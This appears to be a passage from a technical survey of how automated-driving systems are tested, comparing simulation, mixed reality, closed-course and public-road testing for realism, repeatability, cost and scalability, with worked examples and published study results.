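Image scores can miss errors that matter for driving. In an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover about 1,000 pixels. If the simulator leaves the pedestrian out, and those pixels differ from the real ones by 80 brightness levels, the PSNR is almost 40 decibels. If the simulator includes the pedestrian but makes the whole image 20 levels brighter, the PSNR is only 22 decibels, so the image with the missing pedestrian scores better. FID compares collections of images, so it may hardly change if every pedestrian stands a few metres from the correct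 place.

Precision and recall better reflect what the driving system needs, but they do not show when the mistakes occur. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 of 100 images, both in simulation and in reality, and the camera takes ten images a second. Tracking software can probably compensate for scattered misses, but if all ten come in a row just as the pedestrian steps out, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

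Errors can also cancel each other out, so improving one component can make the test results less accurate. If the simulated car's braking distance is 1.7 metres too long, but its simulated camera detects the pedestrian 0.12 seconds too early, the car stops in the right place. Correcting only the brake model would then make it stop 1.7 metres too soon, and it might pass a test that the real car fails.

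*Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) tested how well 13 image measures predict the behaviour of driving software. The study used two neural networks, pix2pix and CycleGAN, to make simulated images look more like photographs, and compared how vehicle-detection and lane-keeping software responded to the real, simulated and converted images. The measures did not consistently track the software's errors, its confidence or the parts of the image it relied on, and the better conversion method depended on the task. Measures adjusted to each task correlated more strongly with the software's behaviour. Because the study used individual images, it does not show whether errors would accumulate or disappear while the car is driving.

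### A detector on the proving ground and in the laboratory

In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure the gap under different conditions. They staged a scenario on a proving ground and rebuilt it in two simulation programs, in daylight, at night, in fog and in rain. They then ran the same object detector, a production model for automated driving, on the real and simulated videos and compared its performance. Because the detector was the same, any difference in its performance had to come from the videos.

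Reway later introduced a single score, G, for the gap between real and simulated perception tests. The experiments covered cameras and radar by day, at night and in rain, and produced more than two hours of data. Laboratory equipment either sent signals through the air to the real sensors or fed data directly into the system behind them. The first method consistently gave a smaller gap, which supports the idea that inserting simulated objects early in the chain makes a test more realistic.

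G was mostly positive, meaning that perception tended to look worse in simulation than on the proving ground. Errors in this direction are more likely to cause false alarms than false confidence, though individual tests could still be dangerously optimistic. Reway concluded that daytime tests could justifiably move to the laboratory, but that tests in bad weather could not, because the models of how weather disturbs sensors were not good enough.

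### Two simulators that disagree

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues asked whether two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, would give the same results for PeVi, a system that warns a driver about pedestrians in a zone in front of the car. They deliberately kept the scene simple, with one pedestrian crossing a straight street from the right.

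A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. Over 150 minutes, it looked for tests that brought the pedestrian as close as possible to the car and the warning zone, and made the time to collision as short as possible. The researchers called a test critical if it ended in a collision, the distance fell to one metre or less, or the time to collision fell to half a second or less. If PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian, they counted the test as a safety violation.

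The search found critical tests in both simulators, but when the researchers reran each simulator's tests in the other, the safety violations and the movements of the cars and pedestrians differed notably. Results from both simulators supported only one shared diagnosis, that PeVi was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 km/h. An engineer using one simulator might therefore have blamed a weakness that did not appear in the other.

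The researchers point to the simulators' models of motion and sensors as possible causes of the differences. The connections between the programs could also have contributed, since PreScan exchanged data with PeVi in step, while Pro-SiVIC sent messages every 40 milliseconds and PeVi did not receive a fifth of them. However, the researchers repeated each Pro-SiVIC test 20 times, used the most frequent result, and found that the lost messages did not affect the outcome. They ran no real tests, so they could not tell which simulator was closer to reality, but at least one must be wrong when the two give opposite results on the same test.

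The researchers recommended using several simulators, and *Two is Better Than One* (2023) did this for lane keeping. It combined the results of two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to failures that occurred in both. The combination predicted failures better than either simulator did alone. However, the predictions were compared with results from a digital twin of a small vehicle, which is itself a simulation. Two simulators can also share a mistake, such as modelling pedestrians who never hesitate, and their agreement would then be weak evidence of real-world behaviour.

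### Simulators built from recordings

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly built simulated scenes from recordings of real streets. One popular technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw the street from new positions.

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, used it to rebuild a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. A real Volkswagen Passat had driven there under the control of a learned system that steered from camera images, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers then ran the same system in CARLA, first with CARLA's own images and then with images from the splatting model. Over 3,144 views, the splatting images came closer to the real ones on every measure:

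| Measure | CARLA images | Splatting images | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 11.23 dB | 16.72 dB | Higher |
| LPIPS | 0.757 | 0.488 | Lower |
| FID | 245.9 | 37.7 | Lower |
| KID | 0.246 | 0.012 | Lower |

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. FID fell by 85%, which suggests that most of the gap had closed. The PSNR values correspond to a fall in typical pixel error from about 70 to about 37 brightness levels out of 255, so individual pixels were still far off.

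The driving results were clearer. The real car completed the street in all three runs, and so did the simulated car with splatting images. With CARLA's images, the simulated car failed in all three runs after about a fifth of the route, leaving the road twice and crashing once. These failures were false alarms, since the real car had none, and replacing the images was enough to remove them.

The paths still differed, with a Fréchet distance of 2.22 metres between the splatting runs and the real ones. The simulated car was outside the driving corridor at 67% of its recorded positions, by about half a metre on average, whereas the real car never left it. The simulated and real tests had the same verdict because the criterion was to finish without crashing or leaving the road. A stricter limit on the car's position could have changed the simulated verdict from pass to fail.

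Three runs are also very few, because a system that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. Since the real car never failed, the experiment could reveal wrongly predicted failures but not wrongly predicted passes. It did not include braking or moving pedestrians either.

*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) tried to isolate the part of the gap between simulation and reality that comes from the images. In a simulator, errors in the sensors, the traffic and the vehicle's motion can all push the car off the path it took in reality. The researchers first measured this drift with perception skipped, giving the planner the objects detected on the real drive. They then switched on the simulated sensors and the perception software. The drift changed little relative to the distance travelled, so they concluded that the simulated images could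 replace the recorded detections. The comparison is sensible because both versions have the same traffic and motion errors, but averaging drift over a long drive could still hide a late reaction to one pedestrian.

Even an accurate rendered image may affect the driving software differently from a photograph. The software's neural network converts each image into a set of numbers, called an internal representation. *FlowSim* (2026) argues that rendered images must also produce the same internal representation as real sensor data. FlowSim simulates these numbers directly instead of rendering images, so its tests cannot reveal mistakes made in converting an image to numbers, such as overlooking a pedestrian at dusk.

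Simulators built from recordings are most reliable close to the path the recording vehicle took. If the system under test swerves around a pedestrian, the simulator has to render the street from a viewpoint that no camera recorded. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a match with the recording does not establish realism from such viewpoints, and dangerous tests are the most likely to lead to such manoeuvres.

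### What researchers have measured

The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues found that few studies cover more than one kind of realism. Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the reality gap, while the other 56 only measured it. Although 94% of the studies reported some procedure for checking or measuring realism, the procedures differed widely in what they covered.

The survey sorted the measures into groups, four of which concern the gap itself. Sensor and perception measures appeared in 107 studies, measures of the system's behaviour or path in 96, measures of the vehicle's physical motion in 37, and safety outcomes such as collisions in 34. Only 61 studies used measures from more than one of these groups, and three used measures from all four. Just eight reported how often the system passed, failed or had to hand over control.

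Using several families of measures is not enough to trace an error from the sensors to the test result. A study could report image quality and collisions without examining whether one affected the other, and the survey could not determine how many studies had examined that link. The survey also covered only peer-reviewed work in English published since 2018. A 2025 model-car study by Lambertenghi and colleagues did measure perception and actuation gaps side by side.

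Some researchers have tried to rate the test set-up instead of comparing results. *MoVE* (Compere, Adkins and colleagues, 2019) presents open-source software that places any number of real and simulated vehicles and pedestrians in one shared coordinate system. It also defines a fidelity metric for such tests, intended to capture a scenario's realism more accurately than labels like "hardware in the loop". Such a metric can help when, for example, only some of ten road users are real. But it cannot replace a comparison of results, because a single unrealistic road user can change the test result if it is the one the car has to avoid.

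### How realistic is a track test?

Many comparisons use a closed-course test as the real-world reference for a simulation. The car's motion on a track is real, although clean, dry asphalt gives more grip than a worn street covered in leaves. The sensors are also real, but they record a simplified scene. A dummy's facial expression doesn't change, and its limbs move in a fixed pattern or not at all. Most proving grounds also lack the shop windows, trees, parked cars and crowds that can hide a pedestrian or cause a false detection. Satellite positioning usually works better under a track's open sky than between tall buildings.

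The scenario is the least realistic part. A dummy starts moving at the trigger and walks at a constant speed whatever the car does. A real pedestrian might see the car and stop, step back or start to run, and the car might respond in turn. Human actors could react in these ways, but they know the plan. The weather may also be artificial. Three studies in the 2026 survey used chambers that generate rain, fog or spray.

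These simplifications limit what agreement between a simulation and a track test can show. If the simulation reproduces the empty track, the dummy and its constant walking speed, the two results may agree every time, but both may still be wrong for a street where a child runs out from behind a delivery van, sees the car and stops in the middle of the lane.

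## Controllability and repeatability: making a test happen as written

A dummy is a poor imitation of a child, but testers can plan its position at every moment of the test. Its actual position when the car arrives depends on motors, radio links and timing, so testers have to measure it.

### Measuring the match and the spread

Suppose that a scenario puts the pedestrian at position *p* at a certain moment. The tester runs the test *n* times and finds the pedestrian at *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, with an average of *x̄*. The typical distance from the plan measures controllability, and the typical distance from the average measures repeatability. For both, smaller is better:

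*mismatch = √( Σ (xᵢ − p)² / n )*

*spread = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / n )*

*mismatch² = (x̄ − p)² + spread².*

The same formulas work for an actor's speed and for the time at which a trigger fires. If a dummy starts 0.30 seconds late on average over ten runs, with a spread of 0.01 seconds, the mismatch is 0.30 seconds. The test is highly repeatable but wrong every time, and only a comparison with the plan will reveal the error, however many runs are made.

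For a moving actor, these values change from moment to moment. Drechsler and colleagues average the spread over a whole run. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, instead take its largest value for any actor at any moment. In their early trials, 997 of 1,000 simulated runs were practically identical and three were off by about 10 centimetres or more. An average would have hidden those three. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no such runs.

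The direction of an error matters too. ANCAP's *Testing Protocol* (2024), which the Australasian car-safety programme uses for tests with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, defines errors along the test car's path separately from errors across it. A car half a metre behind schedule reaches the pedestrian late, while one half a metre to the side would hit the pedestrian with a different part of its front.

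A test is repeatable if its conditions are the same in every run, even if the car responds differently. If a pedestrian moves identically in ten runs and the car stops in ten different places, the test is still repeatable, and the variation in the car's behaviour is a useful finding.

### A pedestrian who starts 0.3 seconds late

Suppose a car is approaching at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. The front of the dummy is 1.1 metres outside the edge of the car's path, and the dummy walks towards the path at 1.4 metres per second. The dummy should set off when the car is 11.1 metres away. If the car does not brake, its front will hit the dummy one second later, when the dummy is 0.3 metres inside the path.

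If the dummy starts 0.3 seconds late, the car is 3.3 metres closer than planned when the dummy moves. If the car does not brake, the dummy is 0.42 metres short of its intended position when the car arrives. The table shows the results for a car that never brakes and for one that brakes at 8 m/s², starting 0.2 seconds after the dummy moves, and so needs 9.9 metres to stop.

| | Dummy on time | Dummy 0.3 seconds late |
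|---|---|---|
| Car that never brakes | Its front hits the dummy: fail | Its front misses the dummy by 12 cm: pass |
| Car that brakes after 0.2 seconds | Stops 1.2 metres short: pass | Hits the dummy at about 21 km/h: fail |

The delay reverses both results. The inattentive car wrongly passes because its front is already past the dummy's path when the dummy arrives, while the attentive car fails because it has only 7.8 metres in which to stop. The inattentive car passes only if the test counts frontal impacts alone, because the dummy would go on to walk into the car's side.

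The example also shows how to choose a tolerance, the largest error that a tester will accept. The attentive car has 1.2 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.1 seconds at full speed. If the dummy starts late by more than that, the verdict changes, so the tolerance on its starting time has to be smaller than 0.1 seconds.

### Robots and soft targets on the track

On closed courses, testers gain control by leaving as little as possible to human drivers. Motors turn the steering wheels and press the pedals of the other vehicles. Satellite positioning tracks each vehicle, and a radio network shares the data so that one vehicle can match its speed to another's. If the subject car might hit another vehicle, testers replace that vehicle with a guided soft target, a car made of foam panels on a flat, motorised platform. The panels come apart on impact, and the subject car can drive over the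 platform.

Fogle, Forkenbrock and Manahan (2021), in *Assessing the Feasibility of Adding Additional Actors to Traffic Jam Assist Test*, describe how well such equipment worked for NHTSA. They tested driver assistance for slow traffic on an Audi A6 and a BMW 540i. In one scenario, the car follows a lead vehicle that swerves into the next lane and reveals a stationary soft target. In another, a soft target cuts in ahead of the car and brakes. The researchers added one or two vehicles in the car's blind spots to find out how many actors they could manage, and counted a run as valid only if it met a list of requirements, including these:

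| Quantity | Plan | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the lead vehicle and moving target | 40 or 56 km/h | ±1.6 km/h |
| Distance from the stationary target when the lead vehicle swerves | 12.2 m | ±0.3 m |
| Sideways position of the lead vehicle and moving target | On the planned path | ±0.24 m |
| Front of the blind-spot vehicle | 1 m ahead of the subject car's rear | ±0.5 m |
| Average braking of the moving target | 2.9 or 4.9 m/s² | ±0.49 m/s² |
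| Start of the target's braking | End of its lane change | Within 0.25 s |

At 56 km/h, a tolerance of 0.3 metres either way gives the lead vehicle only about 0.04 seconds to begin its swerve. Of 342 runs, 39 met every requirement, although the total includes runs the researchers used to adjust the equipment. After the adjustments, six of the eight test versions produced three valid runs in 3 to 12 attempts on a single day. The other two versions were both at 56 km/h. With five actors, the best day produced one valid run in 16 attempts. When the target had to cut in and brake hard, none of the 41 runs was valid.

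In a side experiment on the lead vehicle's swerve, connecting more vehicles to the radio network slowed communication. The average distance at which the swerve began stayed between 12.0 and 12.2 metres, but the spread grew from 8 centimetres with two or three vehicles to 16 with four and 26 with five. These are rough figures from four runs each, but a spread of 26 centimetres is too large for a tolerance of 30. A valid run also has to meet every requirement at once. If each of ten independent requirements were met 95% of the time, only about 60% of runs would be valid.

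Some of the difficulty came from the subject car, which the tester does not control. The blind-spot vehicles had to stay level with its rear, but it sometimes braked at more than 9.8 m/s², harder than the soft target's platform could. The target also could not follow its original cut-in path accurately enough at 56 km/h, so the researchers gave it a longer one. The faster test therefore differs from the slower one in path length as well as speed.

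A crossing with one dummy is easier to control, and testers can change one condition while holding the others constant. For AAA's *Full Report* (2025), testers moved an adult pedestrian target, dressed in ordinary or high-visibility clothing, across the path of cars travelling at 40 km/h by day and by night. Because the speed and the crossing stayed the same, a difference in braking was probably due to the light or the clothes.

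On a public road, the same comparison would depend on chance. A tester can choose the route, the hour and to some extent the weather, but a second drive meets different traffic. There is also no planned position to compare with the real one, so the mismatch formula does not apply.

### Simulators that give different results for the same test

A simulator has no motors to lag, so the tester can put a pedestrian exactly where the scenario requires, but repeating the same test does not always produce the same result.

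Chance and colleagues ran six scripted encounters at a T-junction in CARLA 1,000 times each, with no driving system under test. They wanted a spread of no more than 1 centimetre between runs. When only pedestrians were involved, the spread was less than a billionth of a millimetre. With vehicles, it reached 3 to 7 centimetres when nothing collided, 31 centimetres when two cars collided and 59 centimetres when a car hit a pedestrian. In that last test, a car not involved in the collision also began to vary about five seconds later.

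The results met the 1-centimetre limit if the researchers used at most 75% of the computer's capacity and ignored everything after a collision. Ignoring what happens after a collision matters little in a test of only whether the car hits the pedestrian, but it seriously limits a test of what the car does next, such as whether it stays where it is or drives on.

CARLA runs on a game engine, software designed to keep a picture moving smoothly rather than to reproduce a run exactly. The computer splits calculations among several processor cores, and the order in which they finish can vary. This order can affect the result because computers round numbers, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone does not harm repeatability, since the same calculations in the same order always produce the same error.

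A spread of a few centimetres matters only if it can change a test's verdict. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the software. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this hard flakiness. They define soft flakiness as the difference between a test's highest and lowest score over several runs, using a score such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a fifth, and ran every test ten times.

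| Simulator and driving system | Tests with both passes and failures |
|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1% |

The ranges cover four pass criteria: keeping in lane, keeping clear of vehicles, keeping clear of fixed objects and reaching the destination. A single flakiness rate for a simulator would mean little, because the rate depends on the task, the criterion and the driving system. The same BeamNG driver appears in both the worst row and one of the best. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, and left them out of its dataset.

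Discarding flaky tests is risky, because a test that the car only just passes is especially likely to give a different result when repeated, and such tests are the most informative about the car's limits. The variations are also usually plausible. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests, and 28 looked like normal driving that happened to turn out differently. In 11 others, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The last one broke the laws of physics when the streets disappeared.

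These experiments don't show how much of the variation came from the driving systems. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) tried to exclude that cause by using a trained system whose randomness they could control. They ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and in 40 of them (31%) the number of collisions or other violations varied between runs. At one junction, the car crossed safely in some runs, got stuck facing another car in others, and sometimes crashed. The number of collisions with vehicles varied most, and the number with pedestrians never varied.

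In another scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in all ten runs, but CARLA recorded between zero and five collisions per run. The movement looked the same each time, and a fault in the collision sensor probably caused the difference. The researchers used an old version of CARLA, and CARLA's developers say newer versions are more repeatable. But *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes significant non-determinism in various common simulators.

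Simulated tests can be repeatable. Osikowicz and colleagues also ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and every vehicle followed exactly the same path each time. However, those scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and used a different driving system.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports few remedies for flaky tests beyond discarding them. The obvious remedy is to run each test several times and report how often it fails. When Amini and colleagues ran each test ten times with Pylot and kept the worst result, they found 66 tests that violated the requirement to keep clear of other vehicles. They found only 19 when they ran each test once. Even ten runs can miss a rare failure. To save time, the researchers trained software that predicted fairly accurately, from a single run, which tests would give varying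 results.

Rerunning only the last few seconds of a long test is an unreliable shortcut. Li and colleagues report that most of the eight driving systems they tested lacked what they call determinacy. Such a system might complete a manoeuvre from the beginning but fail if the test started partway through it.

### Actors that react to the car

Perfect repetition can also defeat the purpose of a test. Suppose a simulated car follows a fixed path and should cut in 10 metres ahead of a subject vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. If the subject vehicle drives at 45 km/h instead, it is 14 metres behind schedule after ten seconds. The other car still cuts in as scripted, but it is now 24 metres ahead, too far away to create the dangerous situation.

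Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing*, give each simulated driver a goal. A set of rules called a behaviour tree chooses the manoeuvre, such as following or cutting in, and a planner works out a path that a real vehicle could drive. The researchers tried to reproduce 18 types of situation that NHTSA has identified as leading to crashes between vehicles. Vehicles on fixed paths reproduced only four, while the reactive drivers reproduced all 18, apart from one variant.

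A reactive actor is meant to depart from any fixed path, so testers should measure controllability by comparing the planned and actual gap, or time to collision, at the moment of the cut-in, rather than by the actor's distance from a planned position. Repeatability may still suffer, because the actor responds to small differences in the subject vehicle's movement and the subject vehicle responds in turn. Queiroz and colleagues add that many scenario languages leave the details of a manoeuvre to the simulator, so the same script can produce different behaviour in different simulators.

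### A real car in a simulated street

Drechsler and colleagues measured the repeatability of their ViL system, DynViL ("dynamic vehicle-in-the-loop"). An electric Smart drove at a target speed of 40 km/h on an empty track, and its driving function had to stop for a stationary car that existed only in CARLA. The researchers ran this test 12 times, then another 12 times in pure simulation with a mathematical model of the Smart.

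| Spread over 12 runs | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated street |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | 0.60 m | 0.35 m |
| Position across the road | 0.03 m | 0.06 m |
| Speed | 0.55 km/h | 0.73 km/h |
| Final stopping position | 0.01 m | 0.16 m |

Surprisingly, the simulated car's position along the road varied more than the real car's. The researchers attribute this to their own set-up, in which the simulator and the vehicle model were not synchronized. If the model was slow to report a position, the controller sped the car up to compensate. Stopping positions varied less in simulation, with 95% of them in a band about 4 centimetres wide, compared with 64 centimetres for the real car. These figures are for the subject vehicle, so they combine variation in the test with variation in the car's response. Drechsler and colleagues suggest repeating the test with the control computer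 inside the car to separate the two.

The modes also differed in consistent ways. The real car never quite reached 40 km/h, so it came to the braking point later. It then braked harder than the driving function had commanded, so the function no longer registered a danger. The car sped up slightly before braking again, which the simulated car never did.

The researchers next compared the two modes in four scenarios at 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h. Besides the stationary car, there was a pedestrian walking along the lane, a cyclist riding along it and a child running out from behind parked cars. For each quantity *r*, such as speed, they calculated

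*gap = (100% / r_max) × √( Σ (r_real(t) − r_sim(t))² / T ),*

where *r*_real comes from the run with the real car, *r*_sim from pure simulation, *T* is the number of time steps and *r*_max is the largest value of *r* in any test. They then averaged the gaps for the car's motion and, separately, for the driving function's status and its distance and speed relative to the target.

The motion gap grew with speed in all four scenarios, probably because the model left out effects such as transmission losses and details of tyre grip. The gap in the driving function depended more on the scenario. At 20 km/h the scenarios differed little, but at higher speeds the two with pedestrians stood out. Behind the walking pedestrian, the real car could not hold a steady 5 km/h and kept speeding up and slowing down. In the test with the child, the car drifted sideways, and at 40 and 50 km/h the driving function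 mistook a parked car for an obstacle and braked early.

A scenario's complexity therefore depended more on how hard it was for the car to drive accurately than on how many actors it contained. Pure simulation would have missed the early braking. But a difference between modes is informative only if it is larger than the variation between runs in the same mode, so both modes need repeated runs.

### The safety of the testers

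Safety needs its own criterion because a well-controlled test can still be dangerous, as when a real person steps in front of the car exactly on cue. An unreliable simulation is poorly controlled but puts nobody at risk. High repeatability should not make up for danger to people, so it makes sense to treat safety as a requirement for every test. Testers can assess safety by asking who is near the car, how fast it could hit them and what happens if the equipment fails.

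In the NHTSA tests with the suddenly revealed target at 56 km/h, the BMW hit the foam car in all four valid runs that the researchers analysed, at average speeds below 10 km/h. One of the vehicles in the blind spots, however, was a real Ford. The blind-spot vehicles at first matched the subject car's speed until it stopped, which would have left them beside it if it had swerved. Fogle and colleagues therefore programmed them to stop matching its speed 2.5 seconds before the expected impact and drive on at a constant speed. This made the test safer, but the researchers no longer controlled the vehicles' positions relative to the subject car during the emergency braking that the test was meant to examine.

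## Cost, agility and scalability

Most runs in the traffic-jam trials by Fogle and colleagues were invalid, but they took track time and staff, just as valid runs did. It makes sense to compare modes by usable results, meaning runs that stay within tolerances and allow a verdict.

- Cost is the money, equipment and working time that *n* usable results require. A simple model is *C = F + n·c*, where *F* is the fixed part, which the tester pays before the first result, and *c* is the extra cost of each result.
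- Agility is the time between a change and the first usable result after it. The change can be a new scenario or a new version of the driving software, and a mode may be quick with one and slow with the other.
- Scalability is how fast output grows with spending. Output can mean the number of usable results per day or the number of actors in one test.

### Where two cost lines cross

The average cost of a result is *F/n + c*, so a mode with a high fixed cost becomes cheaper per test as the number of tests grows. Modes A and B cost the same when

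*n = (F_B − F_A) / (c_A − c_B).*

Suppose, with invented amounts, that a team wants to test the pedestrian crossing. On a closed course, it pays $30,000 for preparation and $400 for each result. In simulation, it pays $250,000 to build and validate models of the street, the car and its sensors, then 10 cents of computing for each result. Simulation becomes cheaper after about 550 results (220,000 / 399.90).

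| Results | Closed course | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $70,000 | $250,010 |
| 550 | $250,000 | $250,055 |
| 10,000 | $4,030,000 | $251,000 |

A developer needs only 50 scenarios, each repeated for 11 software versions, to reach 550 results. However, the fixed cost can recur. If the team replaces the car's camera, it needs a new camera model and new evidence that the model is valid.

### What testers pay for

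| Mode | Fixed part | Part that grows with testing |
|---|---|---|
| SiL | Simulator, models of site, vehicle and sensors, proof of validity | Computing, investigation of failures |
| HiL | As for SiL, plus control computers and a test bench | Bench time, investigation of failures |
| ViL and mixed reality | Simulated actors and sensors, positioning, on-board computer, connection to the vehicle's data, mixing software for mixed reality | Track hire, safety driver, other staff, wear on the vehicle |
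| Closed course | Driving robots, positioning, radio links, moving platforms, dummies | Track hire, staff, repairs |
| Public road | Test vehicles, recording equipment, permission and insurance | Safety drivers, energy, storing and searching the recordings |

Mixed reality needs no dummy, but fitting out the car can take a lot of work. Kneissl and colleagues added a lidar, a simulation computer, a second computer that translated commands for the car, connections to the car's data networks and an emergency switch to cut them all. The equipment drew so much power and gave off so much heat that they also installed an extra battery and an air-conditioning unit. They kept costs down by using the electric steering, brakes and cruise control already in the production car.

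Testers on a closed course can make a similar saving. *Advanced Test Tools for ADAS and ADS* (Albrecht, Barickman and Schnelle, 2021), written by NHTSA engineers, compares two ways of automating the other vehicles in a test. Robots on the steering wheel and pedals fit many cars. A kit that sends commands to the car's built-in motors costs less and leaves more room for a driver, but it works only with certain models and cannot steer or brake as forcefully. A human driver needs the least preparation but is less accurate, so repeated runs may use up some of the saving.

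Collisions make testing slower as well as more expensive. According to Albrecht and colleagues, three to five people need about 7 to 10 minutes to reassemble a foam car after an impact. Twenty collisions would take 140 to 200 minutes of a test day, so a driving system that often fails takes longer to test than one that usually passes.

### Published prices

Track operators are the best source of prices. Mcity's *How to schedule time on the test track* lists the following rates, which took effect in November 2025. Start-ups, universities and government agencies pay the same as members.

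| Item | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Whole track, per day | $4,506 | $8,652 |
| Mcity vehicle, per day | $918 | $1,760 |
| Driver, per hour | $85 | $163 |

Eight hours of track time with one vehicle and a driver costs $6,104 for members and $11,716 for non-members. The customer still has to provide the subject vehicle, its own engineers and any robots or dummies needed for the test.

The cost of a usable result depends on how many runs are valid. At Mcity's member rate, the 16 attempts that Fogle and colleagues made on their best day with five actors would cost about $380 each, close to the invented $400 above. Only one attempt was valid, so the usable result would cost $6,104. This estimate is rough because it combines one track's prices with another team's experience, but it suggests that poor controllability can raise the cost per result more than tenfold.

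Prices have also risen. The whole track now costs government users 44% more than the $3,127 a day they paid under the rates that Mcity (2022) introduced three years earlier. Plain asphalt is cheaper. Hockenheimring's *Preisliste Erprobungsfahrten 2026* (2025) lists €1,100 per vehicle per day before tax for test drives at the German racing circuit, which lacks a town's junctions and crossings. Other sites negotiate, such as the American Center for Mobility (ACM), which asks customers to get in touch about access to its proving ground.

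Comparable public prices do not seem to exist for a day of mixed-reality testing, a validated digital model of a test site or the evidence that a simulator is good enough. Claims that mixed reality is cheaper than conventional track testing are therefore mostly judgements by people who build such systems. The claims are plausible for tests with many actors, but the cost of a mixed-reality test still includes the track, the car and the crew.

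### From a change to a result

In simulation, a tester can make a pedestrian walk faster by changing one number, and can rerun every scenario overnight when the driving software changes. Changing the location takes longer because someone has to model the new street.

On a closed course, even a small change can involve several steps. Albrecht and colleagues first draw each actor's path in planning software, then add speeds and triggers and mark the areas that vehicles must not enter. They rehearse the scenario at low speed before running the test and analysing the data. The tester also has to reserve the track, and Mcity requires new customers to sign an agreement and prove they have liability insurance. Customers can cancel a booking of up to three days without charge if they give at least three business days' notice, but longer bookings require three weeks' notice. If the software is not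 ready in time, the customer pays for any hours that Mcity cannot rebook.

Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, found that standard scenarios could need several changes before they worked. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues tried track tests designed for driver assistance on a Waymo vehicle (*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023). In one, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. The vehicle detected the dummy before the cars hid it and slowed early, so the emergency never arose. It also slowed for the parked cars and for a junction further along the track.

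The team removed the junction from the automated vehicle's digital map, covered the track's road signs, parked two more vehicles beside the first two and blocked the gaps underneath them. For another test, they needed a taller lead vehicle because the sensors could detect the stationary target over the original vehicle. The automated vehicle avoided contact in every run, before and after the changes.

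Schnelle and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot be applied to an ADS without modification. They worked for Waymo, which has an interest in how outsiders rate its vehicles, but the modifications are specific and easy to understand. Some of the delay came from using tests written for simpler systems, and a scenario designed for an ADS from the start might need fewer changes. They also warn that a remote software update can invalidate earlier results. This applies to any physical test, and the tester may have to hire the track again.

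Mixed reality falls between simulation and real-world testing. The tester can replace a virtual bus with a virtual cyclist in moments, but the real car still has to return to its starting point for each run. Switching to a different car takes longer. Kneissl and colleagues designed their connecting software for reuse in other vehicles, but the settings that control steering and acceleration are specific to each model.

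Developers can test a new software version on public roads as soon as they consider it safe enough, but they cannot produce a particular scenario on demand. If a certain kind of near miss happens once every 100,000 kilometres and a test car drives 400 kilometres a day, the average wait for one is 250 days.

### More tests and more actors

Practitioners told Knauss and colleagues that simulation could cover the necessary millions of kilometres in a couple of days. A simulated car that drives at 50 km/h in real time covers 2,400 kilometres in two days, so covering a million kilometres in that time would require about 420 simulations running in parallel. Testers can rent the computers for this, and doubling the number of computers roughly doubles the distance covered.

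Real hardware cannot run faster than real time. To run two track tests at once, a tester needs two vehicles, two crews and enough space to keep them apart. These limits matter because the number of tests grows quickly with the number of conditions varied. Testing every combination of five conditions, such as car speed, pedestrian speed, light, clothing and starting distance, with six values of each, requires 6⁵ = 7,776 tests. At 16 usable results a day, they would take 486 days and cost about $3 million at the Mcity member rate above.

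Mixed reality can save the time testers otherwise spend putting actors back in position. One Waabi truck running 2,000 tests in a ten-hour day would have 18 seconds for each, so the reported figure of thousands of tests a day implies very short scenarios, longer days or several trucks. It is also unclear how many of the tests give a usable result.

The number of actors also limits track testing, because every moving actor needs its own positioning and control. Albrecht and colleagues listed 20 kinds of manoeuvre and counted the actors needed to test each one on a track. Following another car takes one, while yielding to pedestrians and cyclists at a safe distance takes seven, including parked vehicles and people standing still. To cover most of the list, they wanted two moving soft cars, four real vehicles under robot control, and a pedestrian, cyclist or animal target.

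Adding a simulated actor costs almost nothing until the computer becomes overloaded. Kneissl and colleagues put one real car among simulated ones, arguing that tests with several real vehicles take too much time and money. Mixed reality makes adding actors much cheaper, but it does less to increase the number of tests because each test still requires a real car.

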